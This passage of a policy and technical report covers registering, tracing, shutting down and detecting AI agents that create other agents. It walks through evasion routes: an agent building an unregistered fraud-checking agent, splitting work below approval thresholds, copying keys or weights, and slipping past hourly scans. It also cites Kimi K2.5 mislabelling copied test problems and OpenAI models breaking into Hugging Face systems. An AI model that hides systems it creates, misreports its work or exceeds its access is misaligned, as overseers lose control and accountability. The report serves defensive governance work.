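An internal inventory does not help a customer or another company find out who is responsible for an agent. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that law must supply both rules and the means of making and applying them, including the registration and identification of autonomous agents.

#### Werbach's three tiers

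*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026), a law review article by one of Hsu's co-authors, bases a registration scheme on company law. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes it a recognised legal object, though not a person, and records attributes that *Law at the Speed of AI* lists as its function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy. Full registration adds a surety bond, which is money set aside to cover claims, and a contract, readable by both people and software, for settling disputes.

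Companies would join because registration brings legal protection, including limited liability. Courts could remove that protection if it were abused, as they sometimes do when owners misuse a company to avoid personal liability. Werbach expects the recorded information to make agents insurable, and the insurance market to sustain registration without a government mandate.

This incentive works only if a company knows it has something to register. The insurer could have registered the claims agent and gained protection for it while the fraud-checking agent remained unknown. The scheme might still help indirectly if insurers refused to cover an agent unless its owner had limited what the agent could create.

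#### The Autonomy Under Law scheme

*Law at the Speed of AI* would instead require registration of every agent that does anything consequential, much as companies must register before they trade and vehicles before they use public roads. Each agent's entry would identify a legally responsible person and the limits of the agent's authority, and software would check those limits before the agent acted. Werbach's scheme mainly deals with breaches after they happen, through liability, the bond and dispute settlement.

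The scheme would give every created agent its own "child entry" under its creator, with no class entries. The insurer would have to register all 500 file-reading agents each day, although software would do the work. The paper leaves future simulations to compare equal controls on every created agent with a mix of group and individual controls. There is therefore no evidence yet that 500 separate entries would reduce harm more than one class entry.

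If an agent escaped registration, banks, airlines and other participants would refuse to deal with it. That would restrict an agent that needs to buy computing power or sell its work. It would do little about the fraud-checking agent, which works entirely inside the insurer and never has to prove it is registered. The paper also acknowledges that the scheme can't stop a person or agent from copying a freely available model onto hardware the scheme doesn't cover.

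#### Registering the provider

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would register companies. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), providers of consumer-facing agents would certify to the Federal Trade Commission that they comply with duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity. Registering companies would keep the register short and give consumers a company to complain to. But registering the claims agent's vendor would not show how many systems the agent had created at the insurer, or what they do.

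### Objections to more records

#### Cost

More entries mean more work for companies that already struggle to maintain a list of approved agents. The three levels reduce that work, and software can do part of the rest. Hsu and colleagues' lowest level of assurance compiles an entry from existing documents and settings without running any tests. They intend it to be cheap enough to cover every agent, with independent testing for riskier agents. Elsayed and Jones also want governance software to fill in agent cards from the platforms where companies build agents.

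An entry that takes little work to produce is also weak evidence, because it records only what the organisation believes it has deployed. Software can't compile an entry for an agent it isn't connected to, either. The fraud-checking agent runs in the cloud account, so a tool that read only the claims team's agent platform would miss it.

#### Splitting and false entries

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. New South Wales, for instance, applies extra central oversight to government projects with budgets above $5 million, so a department could avoid that oversight by splitting one project into two. An agent could similarly create several small helpers instead of one larger system, without intending to deceive anyone, if it had learned that small helpers start immediately while larger systems wait for approval.

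Hsu and colleagues give the example of a bank where one sub-agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Together, the sub-agents do something that none could do alone. Hsu and colleagues would test and record the whole group. A scope rule can likewise add together all systems that share a parent and contribute to one result. The group's boundary will sometimes be hard to draw. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article on identifying the AI responsible for a harm, notes that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what people call a single agent is often several instances running on different models.

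Registers that anyone can join also have a problem with false information. *AgentValve* (2026) reports measurements by Xiong and colleagues of agent registries on three public blockchains, where users can rate registered agents. More than 98 per cent of the ratings had no link to a payment or task. The researchers traced which accounts had first received money from the same source and flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as possible members of coordinated campaigns. On one blockchain, Base, 86.8 per cent of the rated agents had ratings only from flagged reviewers.

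A shared source of money doesn't prove coordination, and these figures concern ratings, not identity entries. They still matter for Werbach's proposal for a decentralised registry on a blockchain. A bond would make false entries more expensive, but only full registration requires one. At the lower tiers, someone would have to verify the responsible company before anyone could rely on the entry.

#### Privacy

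A public list of a company's agents could reveal its plans to competitors, and a personal agent's entry could expose its user. These risks are smaller for an internal inventory, which outsiders can't see. For external registers, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes entries that omit names, the terms of an agent's authority, and the content of its dealings.

AI Frontiers, an online publication on AI policy, has published a proposal for a voluntary alternative. A company dealing with an agent could ignore its identity, check only that it has an identifier, or request particular details, depending on the risk of the transaction. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive information and release it through legal process if the agent caused harm. This protects users better than a public list, but an injured person might wait a long time for a name, and the third party's database would be an attractive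 target for thieves.

#### Advantage to large firms

Large banks that already run their own agent platforms can produce entries automatically. A small firm may have to buy software or pay an assessor, and a surety bond would tie up a larger share of its money. Enforcement could put small firms at a further disadvantage. In a critical commentary, Broughel describes a proposal to make computing providers, payment companies and others liable for dealing with unregistered agents that have no money behind them. A cautious payment company might respond by accepting only agents from firms it already knows.

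Registration can also help smaller companies. The US bill would require large platforms to let registered agents operate on them, which could give small providers access that a platform might otherwise refuse. Hsu and colleagues suggest that shared benchmarks could help banks that can't afford to evaluate agents themselves. Making basic registration free and setting bonds in proportion to risk would reduce small companies' remaining disadvantage. Exempting them altogether would be harder to justify, because a five-person company can give an agent permission to deploy software as easily as a large insurer can.

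## Registering a system at the moment it is created

The limits in a parent system's entry only matter if software enforces them when the parent tries to create another system. One way to ensure this is to block agents from starting other systems directly and make them send a request to the platform, the software on which the organisation runs its agents. The platform checks the request against the limits and writes a record before starting the new system. Every system started on that platform therefore has a record, so nobody has to find it later or remember to fill in a form.

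It is safer for the platform to write the record before starting the system. If it starts the system first and crashes before writing the record, the system runs without an entry. A crash after writing the record but before starting the system leaves the insurer with an entry for something that never ran, which is easier to correct. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Amazon that stores a record of each action before starting it, so after a crash the next process can find what remained unfinished.

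### Why the check has to run outside the agent

Many governance tools run inside the same process as the agent they govern. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a tool can inspect an agent's request but can't control what happens afterwards. Suppose the claims agent asks to run a script that cleans up scanned documents. The request looks harmless and the tool allows it, but the script then launches a second program with its own connection to a model.

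*AgentKernel* proposes a separate layer that also watches the operating system, where it can see which programs a script starts. The team has an interest in showing that existing products fall short, but the paper quotes Microsoft's own documentation for its Agent Governance Toolkit, which describes the product as offering "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

### A creation request, step by step

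*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, sets out a detailed procedure for creating agents. Every agent gets an identity card, a digital document containing its identifier, a public key and the limits of what it may ever do. A central registry certifies the cards. A trusted program called the kernel holds each agent's private key and signs on the agent's behalf, so the agent never has access to the key.

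If the claims agent wanted a sub-agent to read one claim file, the request would go through seven steps:

1. The claims agent asks the kernel for a new card and lists the permissions that the sub-agent should have.
2. The kernel checks the claims agent's card, then the card of whatever created the claims agent, and so on up to the registry. An invalid card anywhere in this chain ends the request.
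3. The kernel checks that the claims agent holds every permission on the list.
4. The kernel counts the generations in the chain and refuses the request if there are too many. A request can set a lower limit than the platform's but not a higher one.
5. The kernel generates a new pair of keys for the sub-agent.
6. The registry issues the card, which carries the parent's signature. The sub-agent stays in the same organisation and computing environment as its parent, and its card can't outlast the parent's.
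7. The kernel hands over the card and records the link between parent and child.

Anyone building this should split the last step and write the link before releasing the card, for the same reason that a platform should write a record before starting a system.

The third step applies the central rule:

child grant ⊆ parent grant.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the child's grant is also in the parent's. If the rule holds at every step, a grandchild's grant lies within the child's, which lies within the parent's, so no agent gains permissions by creating a chain of others.

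#### What the rule leaves open

The rule would not have stopped the fraud-checking agent, which needed no new permissions, so the platform also has to check each request against the list of what the parent may create. Zou and colleagues state that their design limits what agents are authorised to do and does not cover an agent tricked into misusing its own permissions.

A child with few permissions can also ask a more powerful agent to act for it, which Reid and colleagues call a confused deputy failure. Agents are prone to this because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action, not just when the task begins. Limiting messages between agents also helps. In L3M, sibling agents can't write to each other unless a grant allows it. By default, however, a child can write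 to its parent, so it could still try to persuade the parent to act for it.

Some systems have more than one parent. For example, a new agent might combine skills from a claims agent, which can read files and email customers, and a payments agent, which can read files and send money. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes that the child start with only those permissions that its parents share and the owner approves. This child could read files but could not email customers or send money. With both parents' permissions, it could email a customer and then pay them, which neither parent could do alone. Yang would also give the child new keys, withhold its parents' passwords and private conversations, and quarantine it until someone activates it. The paper does not implement this design.

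### Lending a budget

A parent agent can give the same permission to many children, but it must divide a budget among them. Suppose an agent with a payment budget of €1,000 creates one child with €300 and asks for a second with €800. Each amount is below €1,000, so a platform that only compared each child's budget with the parent's would allow both, and the children could spend €1,100 between them.

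L3M avoids this by treating a child's budget as a loan. After the first loan, the parent has

€1,000 − €300 = €700

left, so the platform refuses the request for €800. The parent can ask again for €700 or less. L3M likewise refuses a request for too many permissions and does not trim it to fit. This probably makes errors easier to notice, since a child with a smaller grant than its parent intended might start a job that it can't finish.

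When a child stops, its loan returns to the parent, but with real money, only the unspent part can return. If the first child spent €120 and stopped, the parent would get €180 back and have €880, enough for the second child.

Eisenach and colleagues prove that one batch of loans can't increase the total. The children's limits plus the amount the parent has left never exceed the parent's original limit:

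Σ cᵢ + p ≤ L.

Here cᵢ is child i's limit, p is what the parent has left, and L is the parent's original limit. This has not yet been proved for a whole run with later loans and returns. L3M's budgets also count model calls, not euros. A payment budget would work the same way only if every payment passed through the platform, because an agent with a company card number could spend money the platform never counted.

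### What the proofs about trees of agents cover

L3M's developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that also lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Their main theorems concern checks in the code that actually runs, and establish that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's at the moment of creation and that no agent can issue a grant to itself.

A descendant's grant can include permissions that are missing from the grant stored for the root, the first agent in the tree. Eisenach and colleagues show that this can happen even with the root's own children, because an L3M agent controls its own work folders and can pass on access to them, but its stored grant doesn't list them. The corrected theorem adds each ancestor's own folders and mail permissions before comparing grants. An organisation that compared only the stored grants would get false alarms.

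#### Grants that change later

A grant can also change after creation, and the agent that changes it need not be the parent. L3M checks a new grant against the agent that issues it.

Suppose the claims agent can send emails and payments. It creates a correspondence agent that can only send emails, and the correspondence agent creates a letter-writing agent. Later, the claims agent gives the letter-writing agent permission to send payments. The check succeeds because the claims agent has passed on only what it holds. But the letter-writing agent can now send payments while its parent, the correspondence agent, can't, which breaks the rule "child grant ⊆ parent grant".

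Under the theorem, the letter-writing agent is still limited to what the root could have passed down, but it may be able to do things that an agent in between cannot. The theorem also stops applying once a person issues a new grant, because L3M doesn't limit what a person may authorise. An investigator who checked only the correspondence agent's permissions would wrongly conclude that its child could not have made a payment. The lineage record must therefore show who issued each grant as well as who created each agent.

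These proofs cover only individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks work together as intended, but they have not proved it for the whole platform. They also assume that the Lean compiler and the Linux operating system work correctly, and they exclude any agent allowed to use an unrestricted command line. The claims agent's permission to run code and deploy software might well be broad enough to exclude it.

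### What a lineage record should contain

A useful lineage record lets an investigator trace any system back to a person's decision. The fields below combine several parts of InterSAGE with details needed for trained models, such as the starting model and training data. They are filled in as they would be for the insurer's classifier if the insurer had approved it.

| Field | Entry for the classifier | Source of the information |
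|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code for this deployed copy | Platform |
| Parent and earlier ancestors | Claims agent, which the risk committee approved | Platform |
| Issuer of each grant | Claims agent, with a new line for any later issuer | Platform |
| Accountable person | Head of claims | A person, who confirms it |
| Components | Starting model, fingerprint of the trained weights, version of the code | Platform |
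| Training data | Past claims, with their dates and location | Platform if it logs file access, otherwise the claims agent |
| Purpose | Sort incoming claims into fast and slow queues | Claims agent, with approval from a person |
| Permissions and budget | Read incoming claims and write queue labels; no spending | Platform |
| Start, expiry and actual end | Three dates, the last one blank while the classifier runs | Platform |
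| Link to the previous entry, and signature | Two codes that reveal later changes | Platform |

The source of each entry matters because agents sometimes describe their own work wrongly, as when Kimi K2.5 labelled copied test problems as synthetic examples. L3M deals with a similar problem in messages between agents by having the platform fill in the sender and time, while the model writes only the content. A platform that creates systems could likewise fill in everything it can observe and mark the rest as reported by the parent.

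#### Protecting the record from changes

Zou and colleagues protect old entries by storing in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, a short code calculated from that entry's content. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The kernel also signs each entry with a key that the agent can't read, so an attacker who controls the agent can't forge past entries.

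This method doesn't ensure that entries are true, and if someone deletes the newest entries, the shorter chain still looks intact. For stronger protection, Zou and colleagues suggest regularly sending the chain's latest fingerprint to a public timestamping service. The insurer could then detect the deletion of any entry made before it last sent a fingerprint.

The record must also be kept after the system is retired. Chan and colleagues note that harm may appear long after an agent stops, and that an investigator may need to combine the logs of two agents if the second continued the first one's work. L3M deletes a retired agent's current grant so nothing can run under it, but keeps the history of grants, the family tree and the agent's log.

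#### Recording alterations

The same record can cover changes to existing systems. L3M keeps each agent's instructions under version control and copies their full text into the log at the start of every session. With such a log, the insurer could have found the first session in which the claims agent's €2,000 rule applied.

L3M also checks tools that an agent writes for itself. Each new tool must declare the kinds of access it needs, and the platform loads it only if the agent already has that access. If an agent has no network permission, for example, the platform would reject a tool that fetches web pages but accept one that searches the agent's own files.

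### Identifiers, agent cards and accountable people

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions that shows an agent was involved and, if it is specific enough, which one. Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an agent card to the identifier, much like the card that Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted. The card could also include the agent's goals and whether a user or another agent deployed it. A bank that received a payment request could read the card before deciding whether to accept the request.

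Other groups now use the name differently. In A2A, an industry protocol for communication between agents, an Agent Card describes what an agent can do. According to Zou and colleagues, the card's contents are self-declared and not independently proven.

#### Why each copy needs its own identifier

About 42 of the insurer's file-reading agents are running at any moment. If they all appear in the logs as "claims reader" and one sends a medical report to the wrong customer, the insurer can't tell which agent sent it or what else that agent read, and might have to stop all of them. Copies of one system can also differ, since each may have different tools and instructions. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical sub-agents.

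These identifiers belong in the lineage record, so one class entry in the inventory is still enough.

#### Why an identifier needs a person's name

Even a perfect log of one agent's actions may not show who should answer for them. According to Reid and colleagues, this can happen because several people share the account that the agent uses, because the agent serves many people without recording whose task it is doing, or because the organisation never linked the agent to an owner. They recommend naming a person to oversee each agent's configuration and behaviour. They also recommend managing agents in the same system as employees' accounts and giving them their own permissions instead of a borrowed login.

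InterSAGE ties each card to four facts: who developed the agent, what code it runs, who operates it and where. The operator is a person who has signed in, for example with a Google account. A separate party controls each fact, so a thief with the operator's password can't also replace the code or pretend to be a different developer.

The design works better for sub-agents that reuse existing code than for the fraud-checking agent, whose code the claims agent wrote. None of the seven steps checks the child's code, and an AI system can't be held responsible for code as a developer can. The insurer would need another rule, such as requiring an employee to review and sign any new program before the platform issues a card for it.

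### Shutting down a system and its descendants

Reid and colleagues recommend three controls on orphaned agents, which work in different ways.

#### Passing the shutdown down the tree

Under recursive shutdown, an agent that receives a signal to stop passes it to its sub-agents, which pass it to theirs. But an agent that has crashed can't pass the signal on, so the platform should be able to use the lineage record to send it to that agent's sub-agents directly.

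L3M retires a whole branch of the tree this way, starting with the deepest agents. Before retiring a branch, a platform should also block new requests from it, because a parent that is still running could replace its children as they stop.

Withdrawing an agent's identity does not necessarily stop it. In InterSAGE, cancelling a parent's card immediately invalidates the cards of all its descendants, and other agents and services that check the cards will then refuse to deal with them. But the programs may still be running and changing files that they can reach without a card. Reid and colleagues add that a change in permissions must interrupt agents in the middle of a task, because a check at the start would miss any later change.

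#### Expiry times and population caps

Expiry times, such as the three-hour limit on the file-reading agents, work even when no signal arrives.

Besides a population cap on how many sub-agents can run at once, Reid and colleagues suggest caps on computing resources and on how often agents can call other software. With the insurer's cap of 150 agents and limit of €0.50 each, a crash could leave at most

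150 × €0.50 = €75

of spending by orphaned agents. The caps don't limit other damage so neatly, because an agent can delete an important file without spending anything.

#### When a child should outlive its parent

Stopping everything can also cause harm. If the insurer retired the claims agent and the fraud-checking agent stopped with it, claims already on hold might stay there because no system was left to release them. Before shutting down a parent, someone should identify the descendants that do ongoing work and either transfer them to a new owner or finish their tasks.

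InterSAGE makes such transfers difficult, since a child's card can't outlast its parent's. A system meant to run for years would need a new card with a different parent or a person's direct approval. Routine key replacement could also cause trouble, because InterSAGE cancels the agent's old card, which invalidates the cards of all its descendants. Taken literally, this rule means that a monthly change of the claims agent's keys would disable every agent below it, so an implementation would have to reissue their cards at the same time.

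### The state of identity standards

No agreed standard exists yet for recording which agent created another. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST was still asking what information an agent's identity must include, whether that information should last for one task or stay fixed, and how to issue and cancel an agent's keys.

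According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, the paper received more than 600 formal responses, and a project to demonstrate the technology was still being planned. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the responses and invites further comments with no fixed deadline.

Industry protocols cover parts of the problem. Zou and colleagues compare the main ones as follows, though they are promoting their own alternative.

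| Protocol | What it provides | What it lacks for created systems |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | A common way for agents to find and use tools | An identity for each agent, and rules on what it may do beyond securing the connection |
| Agent-to-Agent (A2A) | A way for one agent to give another a task | A standard identity and a record of the chain of delegation |
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | A way for a person to sign in and authorise an application | A design for agents that authorise each other with no person present |
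| SPIFFE | A short-lived identity for each running program | Who wrote the code, what the program may do and how far it may delegate |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools. Zou and colleagues cite surveys reporting more than 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits in early 2026. Several extensions aim to fill gaps in identifying agents and recording who authorised them. A proposed version of OpenID Connect for agents would add standard fields for an agent's identity and its chain of delegation. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would record which person authorised an agent's work.

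Reid and colleagues are more optimistic, holding that mature standards can already link each agent to an accountable person. Their claim concerns a single organisation that controls all its agents, whereas Zou and colleagues want agents from different companies to be able to verify each other. The insurer could therefore give each running agent a SPIFFE identity and keep its own table of parents, owners and grants without waiting for a new standard, though other companies would have no standard way to read that table.

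### Where registration at creation fails

#### Systems built outside the platform

A platform can record only the systems it starts. If the claims agent has a password for the insurer's cloud account, it can deploy a program there directly, and the insurer would have to search for that program. To prevent this, the insurer must make the platform the only route to the cloud account, which means taking the password away from the agent and every script it runs.

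Even then, someone could run a freely available model on a private computer. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help oversee such systems, because large deployments use noticeable amounts of it. A fraud-checking agent that runs for a few minutes each night would probably use too little to be noticed.

#### Shared credentials

If a parent shares its password or access key with a child, outside services can't tell the two apart. The child can also do anything the key allows, regardless of the limits in its grant, and cancelling the child's identity doesn't cancel the key. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that even within L3M, an agent that can read a key could copy it into a file and send the file elsewhere.

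Letting the kernel sign for agents avoids this problem for the platform's own keys, but many existing services still require an ordinary password. For those, Yang proposes a separate program that issues credentials with narrow permissions and short lifetimes, so a stolen one would soon stop working.

#### Copies of trained weights

A trained model is a file, so if the claims agent copied the classifier's weights to another team's server, the copy would still be usable after the classifier was shut down. A search could find an exact copy by matching its fingerprint to the one in the lineage record, but after any further training the fingerprints would no longer match. The platform would therefore have to control who can read the weights as well as who can run them.

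#### Little testing so far

Zou and colleagues describe *InterSAGE* as a positioning paper and leave formal proofs, speed tests and simulated attacks to later work. The design also depends on a single registry. An attacker who stole its main key could issue valid cards to any agent, and if the registry went offline, the platform might be unable to create agents. Five hundred requests a day would be a light load for most software, but nobody has published results for a company that creates millions of agents.

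Eisenach and colleagues measured how much useful work L3M's restrictions allow. They gave each set-up three attempts at each of 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, using the same model, Claude Opus 5. L3M scored 41.7 per cent with a command line and no review of its actions, and 27.0 per cent with only tools whose effects the platform could undo or had limited in advance. Claude Code scored 59.5 per cent with every permission check off.

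They attribute the gap between L3M and Claude Code to a lack of tuning, which seems plausible for a first version. Lack of tuning is a less convincing explanation for the drop from 41.7 to 27.0 per cent, because both results come from L3M. If an organisation removes the command line to keep agents from creating unrecorded systems, the agents may complete about a third fewer tasks. The benchmark measured finished tasks, so it provides no evidence on whether an agent could create an unrecorded system if it tried.

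## Finding created systems that nobody registered

The insurer had no platform to record each system at creation, so it has to search for whatever its claims agent built. A company with such a platform still has to search for systems that agents started outside it. Both can use reconciliation, which means comparing the inventory with records that exist whether or not anyone registered a system, such as cloud bills or a model supplier's usage log. Staff then investigate anything in those records that matches no inventory entry.

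One search isn't enough if created systems can create others. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, model the growth of unapproved scripts, automations and agents in a company. Leaving aside what employees and their agents add, the number next month is

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ) Xₜ.

Here Xₜ is this month's number of items, δ is the share that the company retires or abandons each month, φ is the share that can create further items, and σ is how many each of those creates in a month. If σφ is greater than δ, the number grows exponentially. Suppose a company has 100 items, of which 20 are agents that each create one new item every two months. That adds ten a month, so the company must retire more than ten a month to shrink the total, and it can deliberately retire only what it has found. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so the model can't show whether σφ is greater than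 δ at any company.

### Comparing the inventory with independent traces

The insurer could check five kinds of evidence: the credentials it has issued, calls to model suppliers, network traffic, computing bills and stored model files. The supplier's usage log is a good place to start. It might show that the claims agent's access key makes a burst of calls at 2 a.m. every day, when no system in the inventory should be running.

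Counting access keys would still undercount the systems, because the claims agent, its sub-agents and the fraud-checking agent may all use one key. If the log keeps the instructions sent with each call, staff can sort the calls by instructions and would find three groups under that key, which the inventory lists as one entry.

| Route of creation | Traces likely to reveal it | Traces likely to miss it |
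|---|---|---|
| Starting a sub-agent | Model calls, if staff sort them by instructions or session | Credentials, if it uses its parent's key; bills that show only totals; model files |
| Building a new agent | Model calls at unexpected times; bills that list scheduled jobs; any new credential | Model files; network traffic, if it calls the same supplier as its parent |
| Training a model | GPU charges; new weight files | Calls to outside suppliers, if the model runs on the company's own servers; credentials, if training used existing access |
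| Altering instructions, memory, skills, tools or permissions | Model calls, if the log keeps the full instructions and tool list; credentials, if permissions changed | Bills, network traffic and model files |

Looking for one kind of trace is rarely enough. The classifier, for example, cost so little to train that the charge might not stand out on a bill, and it makes no calls to a supplier once it runs on the insurer's server. A search for weight files is more likely to find it.

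Network monitoring can also miss unregistered systems. Many products compare a company's traffic with a catalogue of known applications. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications, but that its product can't discover any that aren't listed. When an unregistered agent calls an approved supplier, the monitoring shows a permitted connection but doesn't identify the program that opened it.

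Evidence also has to reach someone who understands it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models. OpenAI's investigation found earlier signs of agent activity that the company had missed or not acted on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### What a scan of running programs can find

Canale and Soulis built an open-source program, Agent Detector, that scans Windows laptops every hour. It looks for programs that connect to a known model service and run commands, and it checks configuration files, installed software and records of past use. The commercial agent Claude Code left all six kinds of evidence they looked for. A short agent written in Python left only two, a connection to a model service and a command shell. An agent written by another agent would probably look more like the Python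 agent.

Behaviour alone doesn't identify an agent. The researchers ran agent scripts alongside "behavioural twins", which behaved identically but connected to ordinary services, such as a list of software packages, instead of a model. Two simple behavioural rules wrongly flagged all three twins and a routine software installation as agents. About three in ten of the rules' alerts were false.

Agent Detector caught all 12 synthetic agents in most of the five runs and flagged none of the nine harmless programs. A company should expect worse results, because the tests used one laptop, most scans ran within seconds of an agent starting, and the researchers had corrected the detector after seeing its mistakes on some of the same cases.

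Their other tests show how the detector fails:

- It missed an agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan.
- It missed an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop.
- It missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary server absent from the detector's list.
- It caught an agent that worked in short bursts in 15 of 40 scans at random times.

Some suppliers also share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector could recognise connections to those suppliers for at most about five minutes after the agent looked up the address. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that kept one connection open all day. Continuous logging of programs and connections should catch more short-lived agents, though Canale and Soulis did not test it. If they covered only laptops, neither method would find the insurer's fraud-checking agent,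 which runs in the cloud.

A scan can sometimes also identify the parent system, the one that started another. The researchers used an AI coding agent to run their tests, and the detector correctly linked a tool server started during one test to that agent. The link interfered with the experiment, so they began starting each test program through a small launcher that exited immediately, which removed the link. An agent that starts another through a scheduler could unintentionally remove the link in the same way.

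Scanning reduces employees' privacy even though Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or files, because its hourly results add up to a record of when an employee works with an agent. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring in advance, and those with at least 50 employees must consult the works council. The detector also shows users a notice about any unapproved agent, so an employee could learn this way that an approved agent has built another. But it shows no notice for programs that run under the computer's system account, so a created agent running there would appear only in the company's reports.

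### Estimating what both lists miss

Reconciliation finds systems that are on one list and missing from the other. The overlap between the lists also gives an estimate of how many are on neither. Suppose the inventory has 200 systems, a log search finds 150, and 100 appear in both. The inventory therefore contains two thirds of the systems that the log search found. If it also contains two thirds of all systems, the total is

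200 × 150 / 100 = 300.

Together the lists contain 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 different systems. The estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300, so about 50 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Allowing only for chance, the 95 per cent range is roughly 276 to 323 systems in total, or 26 to 73 on neither list.

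The calculation assumes that a system is equally likely to appear in the logs whether or not it is in the inventory. This is often untrue of created systems. An approved system usually has its own company account, so it is easy to find in the logs, whereas an unregistered one may use another system's key or run a model on a local server. Suppose the company has another 100 systems that never appear on either list. The two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 300, but the true total is 400 and 150 systems are on neither list. If unregistered systems are just harder to find in the logs, the estimate is still too low, but by a smaller amount.

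Poor records can instead make the estimate too high. If 20 of the 100 shared systems have different names on the two lists and staff fail to match them, the apparent overlap falls to 80 and the estimate rises to 375. Entries for retired systems also inflate the estimate. If 20 of the inventory's 200 systems no longer run, the correct calculation is 180 × 150 / 100 = 270. Both lists must also use the same unit, since a list with an entry for every sub-agent can't be matched with one that has a single entry for the whole class.

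A thorough search of one department can test the estimate. The estimate implies that one system in six is on neither list, so if the search finds 12 systems, about two should be new. If six are new, the company probably has many more unregistered systems than estimated. Such a small sample can't give a precise correction, but finding six new systems would justify searching other departments.

### Tracing where a trained model came from

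A search for model files may find the classifier but not show which model the claims agent started from. The insurer needs to know this if someone discovers a flaw in the original model.

#### Bills of materials, declared parents and signatures

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's datasets, licences and other components. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined bills generated from models on Hugging Face. The bills had all the required fields, but their descriptions of the model, its limitations and its responsible use were often thin or missing. Software that generates a bill from existing documents can't fill these gaps, so if an agent saves a model without documentation, the software may produce a correctly formatted bill with little in it.

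Hugging Face also lets uploaders name the model they started from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which more than 60 per cent of the site's models had no documented parent.

A signature on a model file shows who approved it and whether anyone has changed it since. Because signing typically relies on the file's fingerprint, a signature can't connect a fine-tuned model to the original. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) addresses this limitation. The insurer could still find created models by signing every model it approves and investigating every unsigned weight file. This would fail if an agent could use the signing key. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the signer described the model's origin correctly.

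#### Comparing weights

Statistical tests can check whether one model descends from another when the documents are missing or wrong. Most language models consist of many blocks that each add a correction to their input. For each block, Thakur and Khoury's test multiplies together the matrices that compute the correction and removes a pattern that independently trained models share. It then compares what remains in the two models. Related models score close to 1 and unrelated models close to 0.

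In two sets of small models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. This held after fine-tuning, pruning (which removes some weights) or quantisation (which stores weights less precisely). The language models in these tests had only about 30 million weights. The test also correctly separated three descendants of Meta's LLaMA-2 from seven independently trained models of the same design.

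The strength of a match depends on how many unrelated models are available for comparison. The test declares two models related if their score exceeds the highest score from n unrelated ones, which limits the chance of a false match to

1/(n + 1),

provided that the comparison models are representative. Seven models give a limit of 12.5 per cent, and a limit of 5 per cent requires 19. The two models under test must also have the same number of layers and the same width. A match shows shared ancestry but not which model came first.

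Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is more practical for searching many files, because it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. They tested 15 public models against eight possible parents. The tool named the correct parent in all 13 cases where there was one and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. With a sample that size, the actual rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The tool can also estimate the proportion of each source model in a merged model.

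These methods work less well on heavily modified models. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), extensive further training and structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a network, can change the weights enough to obscure a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir add that deliberate evasion has defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust.

#### Comparing answers

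If a model is inside a vendor's product, the insurer may be able to send it prompts but not read its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works without the weights. The tester sends the same random prompts to the model, its suspected parent and a group of unrelated control models. The tester then measures how often the first token (a word or part of a word) from the suspected parent, and from each control, matches the model's first token. If the suspected parent matches significantly more often than every control does, the test classifies the model as its descendant.

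When run on more than 600 public models with 3,000 prompts each, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the relationships that existed, and 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships it reported were real. With more prompts, it found more descendants but also produced more false matches, because it began to detect similarities between unrelated models.

The choice of controls matters a great deal. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 per cent of the reported relationships were real in the more varied of two collections. In that collection, 383 of the 531 models were descendants, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the reports in a company with few descendants to find. Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method against people trying to evade it. The method is also poorly suited to the insurer's classifier, which outputs only two queue labels and so gives the test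 little to compare.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model descends from another by checking whether the suspected descendant's behaviour correlates with the order of the parent's training data. The test relies on later examples leaving a stronger mark on a model than earlier ones. The original developer would have records of the training order, but a company that had only downloaded the model probably would not.

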